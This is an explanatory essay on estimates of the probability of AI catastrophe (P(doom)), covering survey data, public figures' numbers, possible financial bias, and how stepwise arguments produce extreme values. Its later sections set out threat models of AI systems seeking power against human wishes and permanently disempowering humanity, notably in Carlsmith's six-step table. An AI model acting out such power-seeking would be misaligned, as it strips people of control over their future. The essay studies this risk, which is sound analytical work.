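# Extreme estimates of AI catastrophe: why experts' numbers lie so far apart, and whether financial interests bias them

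## What is a probability of AI catastrophe, and what would make one biased?

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without control over its own future. Others consider this close to impossible. Both groups often express their view as P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad, irreversible outcome. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers a version of this question in 2023 and got a median answer of 5%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

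Many of the people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe earn money from AI, and some earn money from warning about it, so their financial interests may influence their estimates. Two people can also give different percentages just because they are answering different questions. "Biased by money" can mean at least four things, each of which would produce different evidence.

### What the number is a probability of

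*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats P(doom) as a subjective probability that generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. Disempowerment means that people survive but no longer make the decisions that matter. Someone who puts extinction at 2%, and disempowerment without extinction at another 20%, could answer 2% or 22%, depending on whether they count disempowerment. Grace and colleagues included severe and permanent disempowerment in their question. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on a web forum, about 80% of respondents did not count it as doom. Only 21 people answered, so the percentage is unreliable, but they still disagreed about what counts as doom.

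An estimate also depends on the time span it covers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the researcher survey points out that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time. So someone who says 5% "this century" and someone who says 15% with no end date may not disagree.

An estimate of P(doom) also depends on whether it assumes that advanced AI will be built. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several possible meanings of the term, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that, if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), we die shortly afterwards. AGI here means, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing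 catastrophe. Their P(doom) given AGI is 20%, but their P(doom) for the century is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, plus whatever they add for catastrophes from weaker AI.

How far these choices can move a number is visible in a survey from mid-2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked a panel of AI experts for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The smallest and largest of these differ by a factor of 125, and they come from the same panel. (None of them is strictly a P(doom), since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its members.)

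The wording of a question can change people's estimates in logically inconsistent ways. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about extinction. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5%, while those asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome gave a median of 10%. The second can't be more probable than the first, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference arose because the groups already held different views. Wording can therefore double the median estimate without any influence from financial interests.

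*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that a single extinction probability is informative when its time horizon, its assumptions about how people deploy AI, its evidence and its endpoint are clear. Experts would still disagree even if all of these were clear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Language models mostly drafted this RAND report, and human researchers directed and revised it. Disagreement within organizations is also a first reason to be cautious about treating money as a complete explanation, since colleagues at one company tend to have broadly similar financial stakes.

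### Credence and log-odds

A credence is the probability a person privately assigns to a claim, which may differ from the number they announce. It is not a frequency, since nobody can run the century a thousand times and count the disasters. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to compare a subjective probability with events whose chances everyone understands, such as coin flips. A person with a 50% credence in catastrophe finds it as likely as heads on one toss, while someone with a 1% credence finds it about as likely as six or seven heads in a row.

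Percentages are a poor scale for comparing credences near the ends, because 1% and 0.01% look like neighbours although one is a hundred times the other. Log-odds fix this. Take the probability for a claim, divide it by the probability against, and take the logarithm (base 10 here):

log-odds = log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add up. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 10 adds 1 to the base-10 log-odds, whatever probability the person started with, and evidence with a ratio of 1/10 subtracts 1.

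| Credence | Odds | Log-odds | After tenfold evidence for | After tenfold evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about −2 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 91% | 9% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about +2 | 99.9% | 91% |

On a log-odds scale, 1% and 99% are equally far from 50%, and moving from either one to 50% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99. Exactly 0% and exactly 100% are at minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence could move someone who held either estimate. Most people who say "zero" presumably mean "too small to worry about", which could be 0.1% or a millionth of that.

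The scale also helps in thinking about bias. Suppose a financial stake has the same effect on someone as tenfold evidence against catastrophe. It would lower an estimate of 50% to 9%, or an estimate of 1% to 0.1%. The two distortions are the same size on this scale, but the first is much easier to notice.

### Why nobody can score these estimates yet

The normal way to test a forecaster for bias is to check their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this as collecting all the questions on which a forecaster gave a probability close to p and seeing whether the share that came true is close to p. This requires many questions with known answers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts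 on short-term questions, who gives a ceasefire a 17% chance. The number is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of those happened. A single P(doom) estimate can't be tested this way, because calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record.

Using past cases in place of the missing record raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, and each class yields a different probability. AI is a new technology, and new technologies have so far never wiped out humanity. But a superhuman AI might also be a more capable competitor, and less capable species have often done badly against more capable ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes this problem and argues that it is not really one, because a forecaster can choose a prediction method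 that is expected to be calibrated on the cases of interest. For AI catastrophe, though, people disagree about which cases those are.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be of limited help in judging these estimates. If the year 2100 arrived without one, a forecaster who had said 1% would have given that outcome a 99% chance, and one who had said 10% would have given it 90%. The likelihood ratio between them is 1.1, which is very weak evidence for the lower estimate. Only forecasters at the high end would look clearly wrong. Someone who had said 99% would have given that outcome a 1% chance, so the ratio favoring the 1% forecaster over them would be 99. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

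*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-run risks. Because those forecasts could not be checked for decades, the organizers also asked participants to predict one another's answers, as a substitute measure of skill. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand the other side's arguments may end up less worried. But someone with unusual views who assumes that others share them will also score badly on this measure, whether or not those views are correct.

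The other substitute is to score the short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result language models reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, while superforecasters had given it 9.3%. This is evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which depends on many things besides test scores.

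Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the numbers should play no role in government decisions. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who gives 10% to 20% himself, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Nobody can currently show that an estimate is biased by showing that it is wrong, so the case for bias has to rest on how the person arrived at it.

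### Four meanings of "biased by money"

An estimate is biased when something other than evidence about AI pushes it in a consistent direction. A biased estimate can still be correct, by luck or because the push was small.

A financial interest is any stake whose value depends on how people answer the question. Shares in an AI company are the obvious example, but salaries, research grants, book sales and fees for expert advice also count. A stake counts whether or not its holder has declared it, because disclosure lets readers allow for the incentive but doesn't remove it. Sarma and colleagues describe a case of late disclosure in a related area. OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score.

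It is not always obvious which way a financial interest would bias an estimate. Owning shares in an AI company would usually give someone a reason to favour a low number, since fear invites regulation, but a frightening number can also advertise how powerful the company's product is. Researchers with a grant for AI safety have a reason to favour a high number, because their funding depends on the danger being serious. People can also have non-financial reasons to favour a number. Someone who has spent ten years publicly predicting disaster, or mocking that prediction, has a reputation at stake. And if all of someone's friends and colleagues think one way, changing sides is hard even when no salary is at risk.

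Lena, an invented researcher, works for an AI company, owns shares in it, and says that the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI by 2100 is 1%. What could it mean to say that money biased her estimate?

Perhaps her credence is 20%, and she says 1% because journalists and legislators are listening. That would make it a strategic statement, one made for its effect on others. A gap between what she says in public and what she says where it can't affect the company, such as in an anonymous survey or messages to a friend, would be evidence of this. Her trading would reveal much less than it seems to. If AI kills everyone, shares and cash are equally worthless, so even a person with a credence of 50% has little reason to sell because of that risk.

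Or she does believe it, partly because she owns the shares. This is motivated reasoning: she weighs evidence so as to reach the conclusion she wants, usually without noticing. Asking her anonymously would not reveal it, because she would still answer 1%. Evidence of it would be an estimate that changes with her stake, say 10% before she received the shares, 1% while she held them, and 10% again after she sold them. Justifying the drop from 10% to 1% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, so one can ask whether she learned anything that strong in between. She might have, since new employees see unpublished work. Because one person's history can rarely settle whether the stake changed the estimate, psychologists and economists run experiments that assign stakes at random.

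Lena may also have formed her belief before she took the job. Perhaps she wrote on her blog as a student that the risk was about 1%, and took the job partly because she saw nothing wrong with it. The best evidence for this would be an old, dated statement like that one, together with an estimate that didn't change when she received her shares or when she no longer held them. In that case the money hasn't affected her judgment, but a survey of her company could still be misleading, because people who put the risk at 30% turned down the job or quit, and the average among those who remain is low. The same selection effect occurs among people who are worried about AI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees of an event at Harvard University answered a question close to the one that Grace and colleagues had used. Their median answer before the event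 was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changed wording, a different answer format and the two years between the surveys.

Finally, Lena's number may be sincere, long-held and carefully reasoned, and money may affect only whether the public hears it. Her employer sends her to brief reporters, but not her colleague who says 30%. This selection serves the company's financial interest, so it could happen even if Lena owned no shares. Axios describes leading AI companies as under pressure from shareholders and investors to build fast, which would give them a motive to choose spokespeople this way but is not evidence that any company does. Studying Lena alone would not reveal the selection. One would have to poll the whole staff anonymously and compare their answers with those of the people the company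 puts forward. If the two groups give similar answers, the charge that the company selects for low estimates fails.

More than one of these cases can apply to the same person. Owning shares might lower Lena's credence from 10% to 5%, she might then announce 1%, and her employer might choose her to speak to reporters because of that number. All four cases can also occur with high estimates. If Lena had a grant from a safety foundation instead of shares and said 50%, she might be exaggerating to keep the grant, or she might have talked herself into that number. She might have applied because she was already frightened, or she might be the one applicant in ten whom the foundation chose to fund and publicize. The same observations would distinguish these cases.

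## Do the published estimates really cluster near zero and near one?

Taken together, the estimates don't form a peak at each end with very little in the middle, as they would if experts had split into people who are sure that AI is harmless and people who are sure that it is fatal. Some well-known people do give extreme estimates. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the risk at 0%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9% or more.

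### Named public figures

One public list of P(doom) estimates included 39 people on 29 November 2026. The table below sorts their estimates into bins. A range counts as its midpoint, so "10–20%" counts as 15%, and "more than" a number counts as that number.

| Estimate | People | Who |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or less | 4 | Marc Andreessen, Grady Booch, Yann LeCun, the developer known as 15 |
| Only "more than 0%" | 2 | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis |
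| Above 1%, below 10% | 5 | Destiny, William MacAskill, Benjamin Mann, Casey Newton, Nate Silver |
| 10% to below 30% | 13 | Scott Aaronson, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Vitalik Buterin, Lex Fridman, Geoffrey Hinton, Evan Hubinger, Lina Khan, Shane Legg, Elon Musk, Toby Ord, Kevin Roose, Emmett Shear |
| 30% to below 70% | 5 | Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Holden Karnofsky, Jan Leike, Emad Mostaque |
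| 70% to below 90% | 6 | Andrew Critch, David Duvenaud, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Kokotajlo, David Krueger, Zvi Mowshowitz |
| 90% or more | 4 | Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark, Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Of the 39 estimates, only four are at 1% or less and only four are at 90% or more. The median is 20%, and by far the biggest group is between 10% and 30%.

The estimates also form a second, smaller cluster at the high end. Ten people are at 70% or above, compared with five between 30% and 70%. Two of those five, Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a range of 10–90% and are in the middle only because its midpoint is 50%. Karnofsky's main point was that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go below 10% or above 90%. The public figures' estimates therefore partly support the idea of two groups,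 but most of the lower group are well above zero and most of the upper group are below 90%.

The numbers on the list also don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was estimating the chance of extinction within the next ten years. The list gives Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 50% if someone builds artificial superintelligence, whereas *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an interview in which he put extinction at about 50% without a time horizon. Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put extinction at about 20%, which would place him in a lower bin.

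Hinton gave two estimates, more than 50% based on his own reading of the arguments and 10–20% after taking into account what other people think. The list's dates are unreliable too. It dates the 5–50% estimate from Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to 2025, but he gave that answer in a 2011 interview. The dates matter because people change their minds; Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to over 80% in two years.

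A second compilation, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, warns readers to compare the estimates cautiously for these reasons. It also marks everyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI. The mark is meant to note their professional constraints, not to accuse them of dishonesty.

Any list like this is incomplete, and the 39 do not include Marcus Williams of OpenAI or Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Williams gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Nanda said at least 10%, a number he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

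A more serious gap is that lists of estimates leave out people who won't give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, who said 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group thought that far too little is known to make an estimate.

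### Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because everyone answers the same question at about the same time and nobody needs to be famous to take part. The longest-running one comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people responded in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

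AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the invited researchers answered. In the main extinction question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled the answers to three wordings of the question. Of the 1,489 respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

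The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds the quartiles, which are 1%, 10% and 25%, with answers going all the way up to 100%. They divide the researchers into four groups of roughly equal size:

| Group | Range of answers | Width in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least worried quarter | 0% to 1% | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1% to 10% | 9 |
| Third quarter | 10% to 25% | 15 |
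| Most worried quarter | 25% to 100% | 75 |

Each row holds about the same number of people, so the answers are most concentrated near zero and thin out at higher probabilities. They form one cluster near zero with a long tail, rather than two peaks.

The quartiles don't rule out a second peak inside the top row, which is 75 points wide, but the mean helps to check for one. The averages of the four quarters must add up to four times the overall mean, or about 73. The lower three quarters contribute between 0 + 1 + 10 = 11 and 1 + 10 + 25 = 36, so the average in the most worried quarter must be between about 37% and 62%. If most of these people were close to certain of catastrophe, their average would be much higher.

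The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it puts a tighter limit on the size of any peak near 100%. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at most one researcher in twenty gave an answer above 70%.

In one version of the 2023 question, AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, which suggests a lopsided distribution. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 23.8%. If the answers had been split evenly between 0% and 100%, the mean would have been 50%.

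But the mean and median alone don't determine the shape of the distribution. Suppose 90% of researchers had said 5% and the other 10% had said 100%. The median would be 5% and the mean 14.5%, almost exactly what AI Impacts found, and there would be a small second peak at 100%. That can't be what happened, at least for the version of the question without a deadline, because so few people answered above 70%.

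Individual researchers were also less one-sided than the idea of two camps suggests. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. AI Impacts concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists. Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts did find two camps in how people reason about the risk, but that doesn't necessarily mean their probability estimates form two clusters.

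Compared with the surveys, the list of public figures overstates the share of very high estimates and understates the share of very low ones. Nine of the 39 named people (23%) are above 70%, compared with at most 5% of the researchers in 2023. Only 10% of the named people are at 1% or below, compared with at least a quarter of the researchers in 2024. I suspect this is because people with alarming estimates have more reason to publish them than people who find the risk negligible, but I can't confirm this from the counts alone.

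### Forecasters, the public and people who work on the risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first answered alone, then spent months discussing the questions in teams and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%. The median estimates for AI killing at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

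The experts' median estimate for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to close the gap. The disagreement is serious, but it was almost entirely between low percentages, and the typical member of each group was far from thinking extinction likely.

In mid-2026, a newer panel from the Forecasting Research Institute considered a disaster of the same size. Its median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The comparison with 2022 is loose because different people answered under different assumptions. But changing the assumed speed of progress moved this panel's median by about as much as the gap between superforecasters and experts in the tournament. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger might therefore come from different expectations of how fast AI will progress.

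The American public's estimates show an even clearer peak near zero with a tail of higher answers. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked people in the US how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, and more than half of the people gave answers well above the peak.

Even among people who work on these dangers for a living, most estimates seem to be well below 100%. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in that field, estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. These figures are much higher than those for AI researchers in general, but most of the 59 still thought that humanity would probably avoid both outcomes.

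All of these descriptions use a percentage scale, which squeezes small probabilities together, so the cluster near zero is partly a result of the scale. Hanania describes a chart of the 2022 survey that uses a log scale instead, on which the answers spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to 100%, with no cluster at the low end.

Percentages and log-odds both give an accurate picture of the estimates. The percentage scale is the right one for expected harm, because going from 1% to 11% adds as many expected deaths as going from 50% to 60%. Log-odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to bring two people's estimates together.

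The estimates "near one" are far apart on the log-odds scale. Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, says 90% or more, which starts at about +1. Yampolskiy's range of 99.9% to 99.999999% runs from +3 to +8. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says less than 0.01%, which is below −4. The top of Yampolskiy's range is therefore further from Leahy's 90% than LeCun's 0.01% is. Putting Leahy and Yampolskiy in one cluster hides a difference in confidence that would take an enormous amount of evidence to justify.

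Log-odds also let us compare this disagreement with others. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of several famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave it at most 30%. Moving someone from 30% to 81% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. Moving a researcher from 1% to 25%, the lower and upper quartiles of the 2024 estimates for extinction, takes a ratio of 33. So experts disagree more about extinction, but they also disagree widely about an AI question that has nothing to do with human survival.

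### How the question changes the answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how AI Impacts framed its extinction question. The surveys provide some evidence on how much framing matters, because AI Impacts used four versions of the question, one about the overall value of the future and three more directly about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

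Some changes in wording, such as adding a deadline, made little difference to the estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean in 2023 was 16.2% with no deadline and 14.4% with a limit of 100 years. The median was 5% for both questions. Either most researchers who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century, or they didn't pay much attention to the time limit.

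Different researchers can also get different results from similar questions. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and colleagues had got a median of 2% with a similar question.

Wording has a much bigger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't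 mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But if wording can move a group's typical date by decades, it may also have a large effect on estimates of extinction.

Estimates can differ even more because the word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continue. The study's examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave between 0.08% and 1% for the same date, but that estimate was for the deaths of over 800 million people.

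Estimates also depend on whether people answer in percentages. In a side study to its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. Those who gave a percentage had a median of 5%. Others saw some examples of very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was about 1 in 15 million. The first median is about 750,000 times the second.

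The study doesn't show which number is closer to what people believe. A box for a percentage makes it awkward to express anything much below 1%, while a list of freak accidents encourages people to think of extinction as another freak accident. The study both changed the format and added the examples, so either could be responsible for the difference in answers. Such changes would presumably have less effect on experts who have thought about AI risk for years. But AI Impacts asks for percentages, which is a reason to suspect that some of the low answers in its surveys are higher than they would be in another format.

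The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people who answer 50% often have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and mean "I don't know", rather than that the event is as likely as not. If so, some of the answers in the middle of the distribution are abstentions and should not count as a moderate camp between the two ends.

It's hard to tell without asking whether an estimate of 50% is a considered judgment or an expression of ignorance. Christiano's 50% comes with separate estimates for extinction and for AI takeover, so it is clearly more than an expression of ignorance. Irving compares the risk to a coin toss, which could be either. Among people who work at AI companies, 10% might play a similar role. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes a 10% P(doom) inside a lab as possible shorthand for enormous uncertainty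 about a technology without precedent. A researcher who says 10% may have worked through the scenarios and arrived at that number, or may have no idea and not feel entitled to say 1%.

Rounding also distorts the estimates, mainly near the ends of the scale. People asked for a probability tend to choose numbers such as 0, 1, 5, 10 and 25, and the medians and quartiles of the AI Impacts surveys all fall on numbers like these. Rounding 48% to 50% hardly matters, but a researcher whose credence is 0.3% will probably write either 0%, which treats a small risk as impossible, or 1%, which more than triples it.

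Rounding can also make a small shift in opinion look large. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median answer to the main extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%. If hardly anyone answers between 6% and 9%, the median stays at 5% until half of the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2024 the share saying 10% or more was 51% across the pooled wordings, so the median had only just reached 10%.

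## How can unbiased reasoning end near zero or near one?

Someone who thinks carefully about AI and has no stake in the answer can still arrive at an estimate of 1% or 90%. Arguments about AI catastrophe usually have several steps, and modest disagreements about each step can multiply into a very large difference in the final estimate.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose six things have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Someone has to build a very capable system, its goals have to conflict with ours, people have to fail to stop it, and so on. The probability of catastrophe is then the product of the six steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If instead six things have to go right for us to survive, the product is the probability of survival, and the probability of catastrophe is one minus that product.

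| Probability of each step | P(doom) if catastrophe needs all six | P(doom) if survival needs all six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 70% | 12% | 88% |
| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 95% | 74% | 26% |

A person who says 50% at each of six steps sounds noncommittal, but their estimate of catastrophe is 1.6% if they think catastrophe requires all six steps, or 98.4% if they think avoiding catastrophe does.

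People who expect catastrophe tend to think that many things must go right for humanity to survive. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that there is only one way to specify the right goals for a very powerful AI and many ways to get them wrong, and that humanity must succeed on the first critical try. Having many ways to fail doesn't by itself make failure likely. There are far more ways to pack a parachute badly than well, yet most parachutes open. But people learned to pack parachutes by trial and error, which Growiec and Prettner think we can't do with an AI that has taken control.

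Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treated catastrophe as the outcome with many requirements. He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power against our wishes cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

| Step | Probability, given the previous steps |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
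| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

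Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives about 5%. He considered adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the steps, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. One person's uncertainty about his own inputs therefore covers most of the gap between the typical AI researcher's estimate and the estimates of people who consider catastrophe about as likely as not.

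Someone who takes the first two steps for granted but agrees with Carlsmith about everything else gets 9.9% instead of 5%, even though the two agree on how dangerous such systems are once there is a reason to build them.

Some critics thought Carlsmith had set up the problem in a way that favours low answers. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called 5% much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Soares models the risk disjunctively, so any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's model requires all six. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks how we might avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how we might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*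 noted that 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to them a very high level of confidence.

The two framings can't both be right if they give different answers, because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%. Someone who finds 70% reasonable for each step towards catastrophe and also for each step towards survival gets a 12% chance of catastrophe from the first framing and 88% from the second. They need to revise some of their estimates for the steps, which they can easily discover by doing the calculation both ways.

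### Is it a mistake to multiply?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who expect AI to kill everyone, thinks that estimates like Carlsmith's use a bad method. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast from August 2015, when Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

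The low estimate in August may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was to assume that if Trump won four times, he would still have only even chances at the next stage. Each success should have made Silver think Trump was more popular, and so raised the later probabilities.

The same mistake is easy to make about AI. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Someone who gives each layer a 90% chance of working, if the previous ones fail, gets a 0.01% chance of destruction. Giving each layer 50% raises that to 6.25%, and giving each 10% raises it to 66%.

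Now suppose that a person can't decide between the 90% and 10% views and considers them equally likely to be right. On average, each layer has a 50% chance of failing, so it is tempting to multiply four halves and answer 6.25%. But the correct answer is the average of 66% and 0.01%, which is 33%. If the first layer fails, that is strong evidence for the pessimistic view, and the chance that the next layer also fails rises from 50% to 82%. Forgetting this makes the estimate five times too low. (The formula in *AI Survival Stories* uses conditional probabilities, so the error would come from putting the wrong numbers into it.)

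Yudkowsky also complains that people forget there may be other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid very high probabilities. This second habit means that splitting an event into more steps lowers their estimate. Suppose an event has ten steps, each with a 97% chance of happening. The event's probability is 74%, but a cautious person who says 90% for each step, because 97% feels overconfident, gets 35%.

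The blogger jefftk defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky used jefftk's stepwise estimate of the chance that cryonics would work as an example of how badly the method can go wrong. He agreed that it is hard to imagine surprising events and then update far enough on them. But he had used conditional probabilities, and he noted that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will get through each step of a process, which works much better than guessing the final share. The comparison gives Carlsmith's method only limited support, because a business can measure each step on thousands of customers, while nobody can measure how often misaligned AI systems go on to disempower humanity.

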